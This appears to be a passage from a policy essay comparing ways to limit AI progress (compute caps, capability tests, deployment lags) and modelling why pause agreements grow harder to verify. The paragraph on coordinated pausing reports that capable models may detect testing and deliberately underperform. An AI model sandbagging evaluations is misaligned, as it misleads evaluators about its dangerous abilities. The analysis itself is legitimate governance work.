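| Speed of improvement | The level that AI eventually reaches | Dated records of training and use, seen by people inside the company |

A limit on compute is the easiest to check, because chips are physical objects that need buildings and electricity. But a fixed limit gets looser every year as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a company that always uses the same compute still gains about 7 points a year on the capability index. To keep capability constant, the permitted compute would have to fall by two-thirds every year. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is the highest estimate, a fixed limit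 would hardly slow progress.

A limit's effect also depends on what it measures. A limit of 10^26 FLOP on single runs would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026, and would not restrict the experiments that use most research compute. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, therefore prefers loss to compute as a measure, because much of the recent acceleration may come from efficiency.

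Stein-Perlman reaches the opposite conclusion in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He argues that an agreement should slow AI research itself, preferably by capping compute. If companies only stop building more capable models, they will keep discovering better methods, and capability could leap forward when the limit ends or someone steals those methods. A cap on all research compute would also slow the experiments that lead to these discoveries. But inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for as well as how many there were.

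Limits on capability directly target what people fear. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier scheme from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed testing frontier models for dangerous abilities and coordinating a pause whenever a model failed. This allows harmless progress to continue. But a developer learns that a model is too capable only after building it, and tests can miss dangerous abilities. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them. A capable model might therefore do badly on purpose, and a developer eager to continue would have little incentive to check.

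Speed limits are meant to slow AI progress rather than stop it. One version is a waiting period between training a model and using it, which Stein-Perlman calls a deployment lag and ranks second, after compute caps. Suppose a company takes four months to build each generation of models with help from the previous one. If it must also wait two months before using a new model for research, it completes two generations a year instead of three. Evaluators would need to be inside the company to check that its researchers weren't using the model early.

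A waiting period that delayed only the release to customers would achieve much less, because the company could still use its best model to build the next one. The company would also lose the revenue from the new model during its most valuable months.

Combining limits would close some of these gaps. A cap on research compute would restrict experiments that a loss limit does not cover, and tests of finished models would detect gains from reinforcement learning. The combination would need more inspection than any single limit, but evaluators with access to a company's training records could check most of it from those records.

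### Why an agreement gets harder to police

Even a well-chosen limit may become harder to enforce over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause between two rival countries and asks how long one has to respond if the other secretly starts again.

The model begins with a follower six months behind the leader. About 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

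During an agreed pause, both countries stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips. In this model of the race, compute doubles every six months. Because extra compute has diminishing returns in research, research capacity doubles only once a year. The follower remains just as far behind, but if it breaks the agreement later, it has more chips for catching up.

Gan gives the catch-up times for the start of the pause and for month 24. The other times in the table follow from the paper's equations. The last column is an invented example in which inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project.

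| Months into the pause | Research capacity | Time for a violator to catch up | Chance of discovery within that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 12 months | 93% |
| 12 | 2× | 8.6 months | 85% |
| 24 | 4× | 5.7 months | 72% |
| 36 | 8× | 3.5 months | 54% |
| 60 | 32× | 1.1 months | 22% |

Inspection that works well in the first year is therefore too slow by the fifth. The countries can pay for more inspectors, but each will pay only as much as the agreement is worth to it. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months a violator could catch up in less than 6.89 months, and enough monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. From then on the agreement can no longer sustain itself, even though neither country has cheated.

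If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months instead of 18.9, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not work even at the start. Verified safety research by both sides would extend the 18.9 months to 25.5, because it would make cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting.

Gan proposes this as a test for Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips, and large training runs would take place only in data centres they had audited. The five-year pause is far longer than the main example can support.

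The exact dates mean little because Gan took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario and assumed what each country would gain. The monitoring costs are purely financial and leave out the danger of letting a rival's inspectors into sensitive sites, which would make an agreement even harder. Doubling compute every six months for five years would also increase it a thousandfold, which power supplies might not allow.

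The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. If growing compute shortens the time to respond, the agreement should limit the number of new chips as well as the capability of new models. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, that time would shrink about half as fast. Better methods could still speed up a violator, so limiting chips would slow the decline without stopping it completely.

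If the country that is behind had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading American companies are even closer to one another, so an agreement among them would need evaluators who could notice a violation within days or weeks. This is another reason to place evaluators permanently inside the companies.

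### Competition law and the interests of the leaders

Companies that write their own limits can also loosen them when they become expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept this to some extent. Pachocki wants to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into widely mandated standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards in September. Voluntary limits may still be useful before a law exists, because they show which measurements work and give lawmakers something to copy.

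Competition law may block even a sincere agreement. Rivals generally cannot legally agree to restrict what they sell, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies might avoid the problem by adopting the same limits individually, but if each company's promise depends on its rivals making the same one, the result is close to an agreement.

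A government could remove the difficulty by imposing the limit itself, as a financial regulator could impose batch auctions on an exchange. American companies have already agreed to develop safety standards under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that a discussion of loss could further the accord's goals. But agreeing to develop standards is a much smaller step than agreeing to delay products, and companies would want clear legal protection before they agreed to a delay.

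Legal suspicion of agreed limits is reasonable, because rival firms can earn more by holding back together even when AI carries no danger. Limits can also protect the leading companies, since a challenger that must stop at the same level can never overtake them. Altman and Brockman themselves write in OpenAI's essay that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

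The leading companies' support for limits is therefore poor evidence that limits are necessary. It isn't evidence against them either, because a company can profit from a rule that also makes everyone safer. Some of the companies' actions are hard to explain as attempts to protect their position. OpenAI published figures that help competitors judge its progress, and Anthropic offered outside evaluators access without requiring anyone else to do the same. A government could reduce the remaining suspicion about the companies' motives by limiting capability research while leaving them free to compete on price and sell their existing models.

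Companies and countries that refuse to join are a harder problem. If one country restrains only its own companies, a rival may catch up just as AI becomes most dangerous. Gan models two such rules, a ceiling on monthly risk and a waiting period before companies use new models for research. In the model, both lower the risk that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world. Both cause most of their delay late in the process, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability.

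A follower that gets most of its progress through diffusion from the leader slows down when the leader does, so a temporary pause shrinks the lead less than it first appears. The leader can preserve more of its lead by protecting its methods, since theft would give the follower everything the leader's researchers had discovered during the pause. But a follower with strong research of its own would keep making progress, and the leader could not pause indefinitely unless that follower paused too.

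The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, which responds to Amodei's earlier writing, argues that governance of such large risks must extend beyond one alliance. It proposes a United Nations process on verification, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards, and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. This would answer the complaint that a few rich countries are deciding for everyone, but it would probably take years to negotiate. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the compute much sooner. The two approaches are compatible if the US-China agreement uses inspections that other countries can later join.
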